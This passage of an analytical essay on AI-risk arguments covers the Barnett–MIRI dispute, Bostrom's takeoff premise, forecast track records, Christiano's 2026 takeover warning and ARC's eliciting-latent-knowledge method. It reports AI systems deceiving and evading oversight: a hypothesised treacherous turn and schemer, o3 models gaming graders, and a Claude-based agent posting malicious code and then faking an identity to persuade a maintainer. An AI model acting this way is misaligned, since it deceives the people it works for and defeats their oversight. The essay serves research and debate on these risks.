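3. The motivation claim is that a machine will not care about what people want just because it understands it.

The rescue story mainly supports the specification claim. The Outcome Pump has no mind, so it can neither misunderstand its user nor understand and not care. Bostrom's example supports the motivation claim, and Bensinger's essay supports both. None of the three contains the claim that a very capable machine would fail to understand us. Readers understandably got that impression, because a person who blew up a building to rescue someone would seem to have misunderstood the request.

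### Barnett's argument from GPT-4

In October 2023, the AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that GPT-4, a language model OpenAI had released that March, was evidence against the specification claim. He addressed Yudkowsky, Bensinger and Nate Soares, who all worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group Yudkowsky helped found.

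Barnett said he was not attributing the comprehension claim to MIRI's researchers. He focused on what MIRI had called value identification, which he took to mean producing an explicit function that rates outcomes about as well as an ordinary person would. This requires more than a machine that understands human values, because such a machine might lie or stay silent. GPT-4 answered ethical questions sensibly and generally followed the intention behind an instruction. Barnett expected that developers would soon be able to use such a model as an adequate "human value function". They would still have to get an AI to care about the function's output, and he did not claim anyone had solved that problem. But he thought MIRI had described both problems as hard, and that its researchers should become somewhat more optimistic because one of the problems looked easier.

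He also rejected the reply that human-level judgement isn't good enough. The 2007 essay describes "all the judgments you would make" as something of finite complexity in your own brain. It doesn't require the judgements of an ideally wise person. In a later essay, Yudkowsky set an even lower standard, saying he thought it was too difficult to get an AI that would almost certainly not kill everyone.

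### The replies from MIRI

Yudkowsky replied beneath Barnett's post that he had never, since 1996, thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what people would approve of. He said the complexity of human wishes mattered because developers have to get something into the AI's preferences, which they don't know how to do, and a complicated thing is harder and more dangerous to put there. He compared progress on prediction to making smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which might need them even though they were never the main obstacle to building it.

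Barnett replied that Yudkowsky was arguing with "a stock character" who made the cruder argument. Another commenter restated the disagreement in terms Barnett accepted. If human values are complicated, an AI is unlikely to end up with them by chance. But if a program can consult GPT-4, the instruction "ask GPT-4 what is good" is very short, so developers may need to put much less into the AI's preferences.

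Bensinger asked what this added, since a short instruction could already make a program telephone a stranger and ask what is good, and that wouldn't solve alignment. Others answered that a person on the telephone is slow and lacks context, whereas a language model could be part of the system that makes the decisions. This advantage makes human judgement much easier to consult, but it does not make a system act on the answer.

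The discussion also produced a reason to expect that making an AI care about human welfare would be harder than making it understand what people want. Training on almost any difficult task will tend to correct an AI's false beliefs, because they lead to bad predictions, but an AI can be excellent at physics without valuing human welfare. A commenter called 1a3orn objected that developers can penalise bad behaviour as easily as bad predictions. The reply was that a scheming AI would behave well anyway, leaving training nothing to penalise. This returned the discussion to the dispute over which goals training produces.

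John Wentworth argued that good answers about ethics do not alone show that a system contains a concept of human values that a developer could connect to an AI's goals. His counterexample was an impossibly large computer that simulates the physics of many possible universes and keeps the simulations that match the data it receives. It could continue a conversation about ethics as a person would, but it would contain only simulated particles, with no separate concept of human values. Language models are not physics simulators, however, and Wentworth accepted that research on their internal workings could provide relevant evidence. Barnett replied that he had mainly been criticising MIRI's older arguments.

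Soares thought that ethical questions tested the wrong ability, because the difficult part of specification was to single out something that would still be good if a superintelligence pursued it as hard as it could. He doubted that ordinary people could do this directly, so he did not consider a model that matched them a solution. He also recalled predicting in late 2021 or early 2022 that language models would find ethical questions no harder than other questions. That is some evidence that GPT-4 did not surprise him, but GPT-3 had been available since 2020, so he may have changed his mind before he made this prediction.

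### What the earlier texts say

Both sides appealed to what MIRI's researchers had written before GPT-4.

| Date | Text | What it says | Claims it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | Yudkowsky on the Outcome Pump | A safe wish has to include all of a person's values | Specification |
| 2013 | Bensinger's essay | A superintelligence could know our values without sharing them, and we would have to specify its goals beforehand | Specification and motivation |
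| 2016 | Soares's paper on value learning | A machine that understands its designers' intentions may not act on them, and extracting human preferences safely would be hard | Specification and motivation |
| 2017 | MIRI's technical agenda | Writing out people's intentions is "implausible if not impossible", and a system that works them out must also be built to pursue them | Specification and motivation |
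| 2017 | A talk by Soares | An objective can leave out things that people care about, and developers must also connect the AI's choices to the right objective | Specification and motivation |

Outsiders had also noticed the claim about motivation. In a 2015 comment on *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, a LessWrong user explained that Yudkowsky expected that a machine told to make people happy would put them all on a dopamine drip. The machine would understand that its programmers saw this as a mistake, but "it just won't care".

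MIRI's replies are therefore right that the motivation claim was not invented to explain away GPT-4. But Yudkowsky went too far when he wrote that MIRI was "always in every instance" talking about getting values into an AI's preferences rather than its predictions. The technical agenda treats writing down people's intentions as a separate difficulty. Its proposed solution is to let a system learn values from examples, much as it can learn to recognise cats although nobody can write down a rule for identifying them. GPT-4 was evidence that this approach can work for everyday judgements, which supports Barnett.

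Some of Barnett's quotations support him less well than others. He cited Soares's remark that it would be "no easy task" to extract preferences safely from a model of a human. Bensinger pointed out that the passage is about finding the part of an AI's internal model that represents someone's preferences and connecting it to the AI's goals. That connection would also have to keep working if the AI changed how it represents the world, for example by modelling a person as a collection of cells instead of a simple decision-maker. Asking GPT-4 a question does not involve finding that part of the model or making that connection.

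The texts also contain an assumption about timing. In a 2013 essay, Bensinger warns that an early AI may not be able to understand an instruction to work out what we mean, and that "you can't appeal to a superintelligence" for help in building its own first version. In 2010 Yudkowsky praised another person's remark that controlling the earth's destiny was "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English". The remark was about how quickly one ability would follow the other. It suggests that Yudkowsky expected machines to understand English only shortly before they became extremely powerful, but not that he thought language was the main obstacle to alignment. On that timeline, developers would have to choose a machine's goals before it could help them express those goals.

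Language models broke this assumption, since they learn what words such as "honest" and "harmful" mean before developers train them to be helpful. Bensinger conceded that he and Yudkowsky had not expected such good language ability so early, and said this had changed some of their views about AI. Yudkowsky acknowledged that the central role of language models in AI was a small reason for optimism, but he thought the opacity of deep learning was a much larger reason for pessimism.

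In Lakatos's terms, GPT-4 is a counterexample to a step in the specification argument. One could repair the argument by making its assumption explicit and concluding only that people must write out their values if they have to set a machine's goals before it understands human concepts. One commenter came close to this repair by contrasting the older picture, in which a machine works out human values after its designers have finished building it, with a picture in which the designers build it from parts that already represent those values. Most of the discussion was about whether Barnett had misrepresented MIRI, so few people considered how much of the old argument the repaired version would preserve.

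### The author's note of May 2024

In May 2024 Yudkowsky added a signed note to the top of his 2007 essay. He wrote that people were misrepresenting it as proof that MIRI had once thought superintelligences would struggle to understand or predict human values. He said the essay was about how complicated those values are, which affects what developers need to make an AI want. He added that the essay's example was "not about an Artificial Intelligence literally at all".

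Most of this clarifies the essay rather than revising it. In the original text, the Outcome Pump is not sentient and takes no English input, so readers could not learn from it what an intelligent machine would fail to understand. The essay also says a safe genie "must share the same values that led you to make the wish", which is close to what Yudkowsky said in 2023. He left the original text beneath the note, so readers can check this.

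Yudkowsky's remark that the example isn't literally about AI is true but doesn't help him much. The essay compares attempts to patch a wish with attempts to program arithmetic or chess one case at a time, and people had long read it as a story about AI. Rational Animations released an animated version, *The hidden complexity of wishes* (2023), eight days before Barnett's post, and Yudkowsky had approved small changes to his text for it. A description of the video says it illustrates why humanity doesn't know how to make AIs follow complex goals. He may not have approved that description, but the video makes it hard to dismiss the AI reading as a critic's invention. One reviewer of Barnett's post called the note an implausible denial that the essay is a parable about AI. That is a little unfair, because the note says the essay's point matters within a larger argument about superintelligence.

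The note also rejects only the comprehension claim, which Barnett had never attributed to Yudkowsky. Barnett had edited his own post too, putting a warning against the same misreading at the top, and he admitted in the comments that he had added a clarifying paragraph later. But he said he had already stated, in the version his critics answered, that he was not arguing that GPT-4 cared about human values.

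An author's note written after a dispute is good evidence of the author's current beliefs but weaker evidence of earlier ones. Yudkowsky may remember his 2007 intentions accurately, but he also had a reason to remember them in a way that made GPT-4 irrelevant. His older texts support the note, and they are better evidence of what he meant at the time than the note itself.

The two men continued the argument beneath the 2007 essay. Yudkowsky granted that a perfect device for evaluating outcomes might simplify some approaches to alignment, though he thought they would still be too hard. He added that the device would not make human values less complicated. Barnett answered that an AI's goal would then need to refer only to the device's output, which is simple to specify. Although they now agreed about what the device could do, they still disagreed about how much it would help.

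### How the claim has changed since

Zack Davis tried to separate the issues in three dialogues between Simplicia, an optimist, and Doomimir, a pessimist. In the third, "The Standard Analogy" (2024), Simplicia asks why progress in making machines behave more like people does not count as progress on alignment. Her example is image classifiers, which can give absurd answers when someone alters a picture to fool them. After developers train a classifier to resist such pictures, the ones that still fool it tend to affect human perception too, which suggests that it has learned something closer to what people see. Doomimir answers in the series that developers select systems for *seeming* good to them, so one would expect the systems to behave well whether or not they really are good.

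Simplicia suggests that the real disagreement may be over how precisely an AI's values must match ours for the future to go well. In a comment written in her voice, she accepts much of the pessimists' account of superintelligence but thinks AI may do a lot of useful work before superintelligence arrives. The dispute then becomes how well present methods will work as AI grows more capable, which researchers can at least partly test.

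Barnett also restated his argument a year after his post. He said that his wording had been careless and that he should not have answered MIRI in its own terms. His simpler point was that many people on LessWrong around 2015 had expected a general AI to follow its stated goal with rigid literalness, whereas language models usually do what people intend. This version is easier to test because it is about behaviour and does not depend on what MIRI meant by "value identification".

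Yudkowsky and Soares now put the motivation claim in terms of prediction and steering. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, from the website for their 2025 book, says that two minds that are extremely good at predicting the world will make similar predictions, but two that are extremely good at steering it may steer towards entirely different outcomes. This is clearer than the genie stories because it is harder to mistake for a claim about poor comprehension.

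In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), Carlsmith takes a position between theirs and Barnett's. He agrees that a machine can know what honesty is without wanting to be honest, but he thinks early understanding makes it more likely that human concepts will shape what an AI wants. Pessimists often cite evolution as a warning, because people understand that natural selection favoured reproduction and use contraception anyway. Carlsmith responds that natural selection could not have aimed our ancestors' desires directly at genetic fitness, whereas AI developers can train a model that already understands honesty. This is a good reason to think the evolution analogy is too pessimistic, though it does not show how often such training will succeed.

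The o3 experiments by Højmark and colleagues tested something close to the motivation claim. The late version of the model usually followed its grader even when told that OpenAI's leadership wanted something else. So, at least without safety training, information about its developers' wishes was not enough to make the model comply. The result also gives the specification claim a new form. Developers no longer need to write out all of human morality, but they still have to design rewards, and a model may pursue what a badly designed reward favours.

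### Telling a misreading from a moved goalpost

Nobody had agreed in advance what would count as success for the genie stories, so it is hard to tell whether someone later asked for more. The best test is whether the stricter demand appears in something the author wrote before the new evidence arrived. People in MIRI's circle had written that an AI must care about human values by 2013 at the latest, so anyone who thought that GPT-4 refuted the whole argument had misread it.

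This test applies to each claim separately, and the specification claim does less well. In his 2017 talk, Soares used the scene from *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse orders a magic broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. He called this "pretty realistic" as fictional depictions of AI go. By 2023 a reader could fairly object that language models did not treat simple requests this way. Bensinger replied that the example concerned the difficulty of defining even a small task so that a system could safely *maximize* its objective. The talk does discuss a system that maximizes an objective, so Bensinger did not invent this condition. But his reply limits the example to such systems and has little bearing on a chatbot that isn't one. He also conceded that the example might not be very useful, which someone merely changing the claim to avoid refutation would not usually admit.

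Another test is to ask what the author would have said if someone had described the new evidence beforehand. Bensinger was sure that Yudkowsky in 2008 would not have thought that early progress in language solved a major part of alignment. Bensinger is probably right, given how much the texts emphasize motivation. But the test relies on colleagues' memories, and Yudkowsky wished someone had archived their old conversations so that he could point to them.

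A prediction about timing, recorded in advance, would have settled more of the dispute. If Yudkowsky had written in 2010 that no program would judge everyday outcomes as well as an ordinary adult until the last year before superintelligence, GPT-4 would by now be strong evidence against him. If he had predicted that such programs would arrive early but that developers would still be unable to control the programs' goals, GPT-4 would have confirmed the first claim without settling the second.

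Barnett offered to bet on whether AI would soon distinguish good outcomes from bad ones as reliably as people do, and asked Soares to name a related task that humans could do but models still could not do by, say, 2028. Soares suggested training a model only on text from before 1990 and asking it what superintelligent machines should do. He expected that it would not independently propose directing them toward what people would want after careful reflection, rather than toward a fixed list of values. Someone could test this prediction, but Soares said the test was only loosely related to the ability he had in mind. Even if the model proved him wrong, he and Barnett could still disagree about whether it would help align a superintelligence.

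## The case for AI catastrophe after sudden takeoff was questioned

Yudkowsky and his colleagues expected developers to have only one chance to give a powerful machine the right goals. Whether they are right depends partly on how quickly the machine becomes powerful. In 2014, Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* made what was then the most detailed case for AI catastrophe, and it relied on AI becoming powerful very quickly. Over the next six years, several people who shared Bostrom's concern came to doubt that premise. Many of them still thought AI could end in disaster, but for other reasons.

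### What the jump did in Bostrom's argument

Bostrom used the word takeoff for the period in which machines go from roughly human intelligence to far beyond it. He thought this would more likely take somewhere between minutes and a few years than decades. In simplified form, he argued as follows:

1. A machine about as clever as a person could help improve its own design, so its abilities might rise very quickly.
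2. The first project to reach this point would leave its rivals so far behind that its system could take over the world. Bostrom called this a decisive strategic advantage.
3. The system could have almost any goal, and most goals would give it reason to gather resources and stop people from interfering.
4. A system with the wrong goal would cooperate until nobody could stop it, and then turn on its makers. Bostrom called this the treacherous turn.
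5. So catastrophe is a likely outcome, and developers would get no chance to learn from it.

In 2019 Tom Adamczewski published an analysis he had written at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed. He argued that the book assumes a discontinuity, in which superintelligence arrives through a jump in one system's abilities rather than through gradual progress. Without a jump, rivals would have systems nearly as good as the leader's, and developers could learn from the failures of weaker systems. Some of those systems would presumably try to hide their goals and do it badly, which would warn people about the treacherous turn.

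AI progress can be fast without a sudden jump. Suppose the leading project is six months ahead of the next one. If AI capability doubles every year on some scale, the leader is ahead by a factor of about 1.4. If capability grows a thousandfold in a year, the factor is about 32, even though progress is smooth. A speaker in Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* complained that people talk past each other when they argue about "fast versus slow takeoff", and recommended comparing concrete stories instead. In a sudden takeoff, AI has little effect on the world until one system leaps ahead. In a gradual takeoff, weaker systems transform the world first, though the whole process may still take only a few years.

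### Hanson, Christiano and Grace

The economist Robin Hanson had debated the question with Yudkowsky in 2008. Both expected growth to become much faster eventually, but they disagreed about how sudden and concentrated the change would be. Hanson thought intelligence depends on many separate skills and innovations. Since firms buy, sell and copy innovations, he did not expect one project to outgrow the rest of the world.

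Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped invent the method of training language models on human ratings, defended the gradual view in *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018). He argued that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so someone will build a slightly worse version of an incredibly powerful AI first, and that version will already transform the economy and military power. From this he predicted that world output will double over some complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, while at the more usual 3% it takes about 23 years.

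Supporters of a sudden takeoff often pointed to chimpanzees, whose achievements differ from ours far more than their brains do. Christiano replied that evolution had hardly been selecting chimpanzees for the ability to build technology, whereas AI developers try to make their systems useful at every stage. A commenter then asked about John von Neumann, whose brain was about the same size as an average person's. Christiano conceded that his reply was a bit weaker in this case. He also looked up running speeds and land speed records for an analogy, and posted them even though they seemed to count against him.

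Katja Grace's group, AI Impacts, studied how often other technologies had improved in sudden jumps. Large jumps are rare, though nuclear weapons were one, and in 2018 the group said that no argument it had seen gave good reason to expect one in AI. Yudkowsky thought such comparisons proved little, because people can always find precursors afterwards. The first nuclear reactor was nearly self-sustaining an hour before it became fully so, but it produced almost no power. The Wright brothers also built prototypes, but these did not fly at a fifth of the final plane's speed.

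None of the critics had shown that a jump was impossible. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano still gave a fast takeoff a probability of about one third. His alternative, a slow takeoff, was not very comforting either. One commenter thought "slow takeoff" was a misleading name for something that would be over in a few years, and Christiano had warned in the post that people could easily fail to prepare in time.

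### What took the place of the jump

Adamczewski found that Christiano and Grace no longer assumed a sudden jump in AI capabilities but still relied on the alignment problem. They argued that if developers deploy AI throughout the economy before solving that problem, human values will gradually lose their influence over what happens. This loss of control only requires AI systems together to be stronger than people, whereas a takeover by one system requires it to be far stronger than other AI systems.

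Others had moved away from alignment altogether and worried that people would misuse AI, that it would make war between great powers more likely, or that competition would erode what people value. Adamczewski noted that few of these are existential risks, which threaten to destroy humanity's long-term future. He also found the newer arguments less detailed than Bostrom's.

An obvious gap in the gradual argument is why developers wouldn't fix early systems that are weak and visibly misaligned. One commenter answered that a flaw can be easy to see but hard to repair, and that companies may keep using a flawed system because it is good enough at its current level of ability. Another imagined decades of worsening accidents in which some countries ban the research and others speed it up, until one accident is too large to recover from. Both stories are plausible, but they depend on how governments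 and companies behave far more than Bostrom's argument does.

Adamczewski's analysis drew few replies. On the Effective Altruism Forum, where it was posted as *A shift in arguments for AI risk*, a commenter said there had not been much discussion. On LessWrong, someone else was reluctant to comment because the author did not seem to be there to answer.

Ben Garfinkel, another researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, reached similar conclusions in an interview for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020). He doubted that one system would leap ahead in a world that already had many highly capable ones. If progress is gradual, he said, people should see small versions of the safety problems before large ones. He compared this to climate change, where warning has not solved the problem but has been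 much better than waking up one day to a different climate.

Garfinkel also criticised predicting what AI systems developers will build from what most possible systems would be like. Most ways of building an aeroplane, for example, leave at least one window open, but nobody expects to fly in such a plane. The counting argument for scheming relies on a similar inference.

He was uncomfortable that donors had given millions of dollars and many people had changed careers because of these arguments, even though few sceptical experts had gone through the classic ones point by point. The newer arguments seemed more plausible to him, but many existed only as a couple of blog posts. He still favoured expanding work on AI safety, because it was neglected and there were some plausible ways to help.

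### Were the old arguments only applied too literally?

On the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter called Sammy replied that the classic arguments were correct in the abstract but that people had applied them too literally. There are good reasons to think that sufficiently capable AI will cause very fast progress, but people wrongly assumed that this progress must happen suddenly and inside one particular machine. Similarly, an intelligent system can in principle have almost any goal, but concluding that the systems people actually build will have dangerous ones requires further assumptions. Sammy compared the change to the early years of a science, when researchers fill in a vague picture with detail.

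Garfinkel agreed about the claims concerning AI goals, which he had never thought false, only far too weak to establish a high risk by themselves. But he did not accept the same defence of the claim about a sudden jump, because Yudkowsky had argued in the debate with Hanson for growth that was sudden, extreme and concentrated in one place. If such growth is unlikely, the classic case contained a mistaken premise as well as a gap in the argument.

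Garfinkel is right about this, since the debate with Hanson was about the very detail that Sammy's reply treats as an overly literal reading. The idea that Garfinkel called the intuitive core survives. If we build systems that are more powerful than we are and have different goals, we could not stop them, and the differences may be hard to detect beforehand. In Lakatos's terms, this idea is the hard core of a research programme, and the assumption of a sudden takeoff belonged to its protective belt.

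### Learning or rationalization

People often keep a belief after losing their first reason for it, and they can be right to. Doctors kept recommending clean water after they stopped believing that bad air caused cholera, because the new theory supported the advice even better. But someone determined to keep a conclusion can keep finding new reasons for it indefinitely.

When someone's reasons for a belief change, their confidence in it usually should too. Suppose someone thinks that takeoff has a 60% chance of being sudden, and that catastrophe has a 50% chance if takeoff is sudden and a 10% chance if it is gradual. Her overall estimate is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 34%. If she becomes certain that takeoff will be gradual, her estimate should fall to 10%. To stay at 34%, she needs a reason to think a gradual takeoff is more than three times as dangerous as she had believed. She may have one,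 but she should be able to say what it is, and it is more convincing if someone proposed it before the sudden takeoff premise was questioned.

Christiano and Grace also defended a somewhat different conclusion from Bostrom's, and Adamczewski thought they were undecided about whether to call the harm existential. That looks more like learning than like searching for any argument that would support the same conclusion.

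A community can also seem to rationalize when none of its members did. One commenter on Adamczewski's analysis suggested that people who worried about misuse already existed in 2010 and joined the group later. Another pointed out that many people who cited the jump had never considered it likely, only probable enough to prepare for. Hearing that it was unlikely therefore gave them little reason to change their priorities. The test works best on individuals with a written record for these reasons.

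### "Unfalsifiable stories of doom"

Matthew Barnett, who had earlier argued that GPT-4 was evidence against MIRI's views, made the harshest version of the complaint with his co-founders at Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) objected that the AI safety community has no standard argument that a critic can answer. They took *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares, as the nearest thing to one and found it full of parables. They argued that the theory makes predictions about future superintelligence but no testable ones about the systems that come before it.

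Yudkowsky and Soares had cited strange behaviour in existing models, including blackmail, cheating on coding tasks and flattery, as evidence that AI develops alien drives. Barnett and colleagues answered that humans do all of these things, so the behaviour fits a theory of human-like drives better. This is monster-adjusting, with the usual weakness that the theory rules out very little, because humans have done so many things. Barnett and colleagues, too, need to say what behaviour would count against their theory.

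Barnett and colleagues also disputed a claim that had partly replaced sudden takeoff in the case for catastrophe. Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish the time before an AI could kill everyone from the time after. They argue that engineers can test their methods only before that point, but the methods have to work on the first try after it. Barnett and colleagues asked why anyone should expect such a sharp line. Their example was Microsoft, which is hard to control but still cannot take over the world. They expect AI systems to pass through many such intermediate stages, giving developers time to correct mistakes. They cited the progress from GPT-1 to GPT-5, during which repeated releases and repairs made models much more controllable.

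The claim about before and after does not strictly require a sudden jump in capability, because even an AI that grows slowly has some first moment at which it could win. Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI to dragons that cooperate until they are all fully grown. But gradual growth matters if failures in weaker systems resemble those in stronger ones, because engineers can then study the problem in advance. The disagreement is therefore about whether a system behaves differently once it could win, and researchers can partly study that by testing whether models behave differently when their inputs suggest that nobody is watching.

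Forum replies mostly defended the use of arguments that lack direct evidence. One commenter wrote that some dangerous behaviours may not appear until models are very capable, and that answering a logical argument by asking for data is "silly". The argument's premises about how training works still need support, even though a valid argument deserves an answer on its own terms. The book also claims far more than that disaster is possible. A better reply was that alien drives are irrelevant, because a human who became superintelligent would also be dangerous simply by having different preferences from other people. The case for catastrophe then no longer depends on the premise that Barnett and colleagues had attacked most successfully. The commenter also rejected their claim that superintelligent AI should be acceptable if it is morally similar to humans.

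### The record of predictions

If the charge of unfalsifiability is fair, there should be few predictions to check. Most of the existing ones concern how fast AI would improve. Christiano and Yudkowsky jointly published one such disagreement on LessWrong in February 2022. Christiano gave AI at most an 8% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. Because Yudkowsky's probability was at least twice Christiano's, the result should at least double the odds of his view relative to Christiano's, as far as one question can distinguish the two views.

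Forecasters have also begun to check past predictions against results. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own scenario of rapid progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of results. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) disputed a newer forecast by the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027.

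| Forecast | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Christiano, 2018: world output doubles in four years before it doubles in one | Neither has happened |
| Yudkowsky, 2022: at least a 16% chance of Olympiad gold by 2025 | It happened |
| Christiano, 2022: at most an 8% chance of the same | It happened |
| Steven Byrnes, about 2023: language models will level off and mainly assist skilled people | Looks wrong in mathematics |
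| Todd, March 2025: the abilities that existing trends implied for the end of 2026 | Too slow |
| Superforecasters, people with strong records on geopolitical questions | Underestimated progress most, according to Todd |
| AI company leaders | Slightly too optimistic, according to Todd |
| AI 2027, for the year 2025 | Measured progress ran at about 65% of the predicted pace, or 75% on data up to July 2026, according to Lifland and Kokotajlo |
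| AI Futures Project, 2026: a 35–65% chance that AI matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks by the end of 2027 | Open |
| Tadepalli, November 2026: this is unlikely | Open |

People who expected slow progress have made the least accurate forecasts, but AI 2027 predicted faster progress than has occurred. None of the forecasts settled so far tests whether AI will try to take control, so these results barely count against a sceptic who expected rapid progress and thinks alignment is manageable.

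A separate exchange shows how hard it is to work out what a view predicts when its holder has not made a prediction. A supporter of the gradual view assumed that a sudden takeoff could come when general AI systems were earning anything from $10 million to $10 trillion a year, with equal probability for each of the six tenfold ranges. The supporter guessed that revenue would be about $1 billion in 2023. Reaching that level without a sudden takeoff would rule out two of the six ranges, leaving two thirds of the probability, so the odds should shift towards the gradual view by a factor of 1.5. At $100 billion the factor would be 3.

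Byrnes objected that this attributed to him a claim he had not made. He argued that his belief in a sudden takeoff did not predict the revenue of systems he considered a different kind of technology, just as the law of conservation of energy does not predict how quickly tritium decays. The reply was that anyone who expects a sudden takeoff must at least think that earlier AI won't transform the world. That is correct, so the sudden view does rule something out. But Byrnes was also right that $1 billion was an easy test for both sides to pass, because translation alone was reportedly a $60 billion industry and machines were already doing some of it badly in the 1990s.

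By Lakatos's test, the worried side has some successes. It had long warned that systems trained for reward might pursue the reward itself, and the o3 experiments found such behaviour. But Yudkowsky and Soares did not foresee that language models would be so easy to make friendly in ordinary use, which Barnett and colleagues rightly count against them. That result counts in favour of the sceptical programme, which expects people to make AI safe by trial and error. Sceptics have done badly when they relied on AI improving slowly.

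The worried side's position has also become more specific. Williams (2026), writing as a sceptic in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, thought the common view too serious to dismiss and summarised it as three claims: AI will automate most AI research within a few years, this will quickly produce systems far beyond any human, and those systems will transform the world soon afterwards. Anyone can check the first claim before the other two come true or fail.

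### Christiano's warning in 2026

In September 2026 Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that he now saw a meaningful risk of losing control of AI "in the very near term". He put this risk at 4% over one year and 15% over three, and called these numbers subjective.

He gave two main reasons. The first is that AI may soon do all the work of AI research, so that each improvement provides more and better researchers to find the next one. He thought algorithms could improve more in the six months after that point than they had in nearly a decade. The second is that developers train AI agents to get as much reward as they can, which may lead the agents to seek power and hide what they are doing. Christiano wrote that this had long seemed possible in theory, and that recent incidents suggested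 it was more than theoretical.

At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November, a speaker began with what he called his most important sentence, that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that he explained a takeover would put AI systems with their own goals in charge, and that people trying to stop them would be as powerless as someone trying to stop the US military. He called the three-year risk "something like a coin flip" if development continues at full speed.

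*'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports Christiano and Geoffrey Hinton's argument that training rewards AI for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. Christiano's example came from a safety test by the UK AI Security Institute. An agent running on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code to complete a task, then created a second identity to persuade the software's maintainer that the code was reasonable. Garfinkel had expected a gradual takeoff to produce early, visible failures of this kind. Christiano does not think the industry is on course to use such warnings well enough.

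The following week he told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that the risk over the next year was more like 10% than 1%. He put the chance of superintelligence within a year at perhaps one in three if developers did not slow down. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, he cited hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems had produced in about a month. He also cited a finding about Anthropic by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

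Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) described Christiano as a longstanding believer in a relatively gradual takeoff. His current forecast fits badly with the outcome he favoured in 2018. If superintelligence came in 2027 and doubled world output during 2028, a gradual takeoff by his old definition would require output to have doubled between 2024 and 2028. Output growing at 3% a year would have risen by about 6% in the first two of those years. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote AI 2027, had objected to the definition, arguing that people could lose control of AI before economic growth sped up at all.

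The fast takeoff in Bostrom's argument has therefore returned, but without the lone system that leaps ahead of a world with little other AI. Christiano describes companies automating their own research with systems that millions of people already use. There are signs that he learned from the evidence rather than just finding a new reason for an old number. He had all along given a fast takeoff a probability of about one third, he wrote openly that his view had changed, and he named the evidence that changed it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, also thought that, apart from the timing, Christiano might have described much the same world in 2016.

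They do not make his new premise true. He calls the evidence for self-sustaining acceleration very uncertain, and Tadepalli argues that METR's finding concerns only the automation of AI research. AI might become superhuman at AI research and still lack the data to master other fields.

If no takeover happens by November 2027, the odds between someone who gave it a 10% chance and someone who gave it 1% would shift by a factor of only 0.90/0.99, or about 9%. The forecast of superintelligence is easier to test, since its absence would shift the odds by about a third in favour of someone who had given it 2%. But that forecast assumes that developers don't slow down, and Christiano is urging them to stop improving their algorithms until their security is better.

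## Eliciting latent knowledge: counterexamples as a research method

In most of the disputes so far, people argued about what would count as a counterexample only after someone had produced one. When the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that Christiano founded in 2021, published a problem and attacked its own solutions, it said beforehand what a successful attack would have to show.

### The diamond and the camera

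*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) introduces the problem with an example in which an AI controls a vault that contains a diamond. One part of the AI, the predictor, takes camera footage and a possible plan of action and predicts what the camera will show next. The AI searches for a plan whose predicted footage looks good to people. Many plans are too complicated for anyone to follow, so people can judge them only by the footage. But a plan that replaces the diamond with a fake produces the same footage as one that protects it.

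To predict that the camera will still show a diamond after such a swap, the predictor has to represent the swap somewhere in its calculations. Christiano and colleagues call this latent knowledge. They want to train a second part, the reporter, to read those calculations and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?"

The obvious method is to train the reporter on simple cases, where people are sure of the answer, and hope that it keeps answering correctly in harder ones. Two very different reporters would do well in this training. A direct translator puts what the predictor has worked out into human terms, while a human simulator gives the answer a person would reach from the footage. If people judge all of 10,000 training cases correctly, both reporters score 10,000, and they disagree only later, when a trick is good enough to fool people. If people misjudge 50 of the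 cases, the human simulator still scores 10,000 because it copies the mistakes, but the direct translator scores 9,950.

### Builder and breaker

Christiano and colleagues describe their method as a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a training strategy. The breaker then describes a world in which it fails, including how the predictor works there and which bad reporter the training could produce. The builder can argue that this world is inconsistent or implausible. If that doesn't work, the builder has to propose a new strategy.

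The breaker's world can be unlikely. In the standard one, both the predictor and the humans reason with Bayes nets, which are networks of variables linked by probabilities. The humans' net might have one variable for the diamond's location, while the predictor's has a variable for what is at each point in space. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" says that real networks will probably be much messier, but that there is no apparent reason why a good strategy should fail if a network did work this way.

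A counterexample has to meet three conditions:

1. The model understands the question.
2. Its answer is clearly wrong, about something concrete such as whether a diamond is in a room.
3. It knows that the answer is wrong. The best sign of this is that it correctly predicts the consequences of an event while denying that the event happened.

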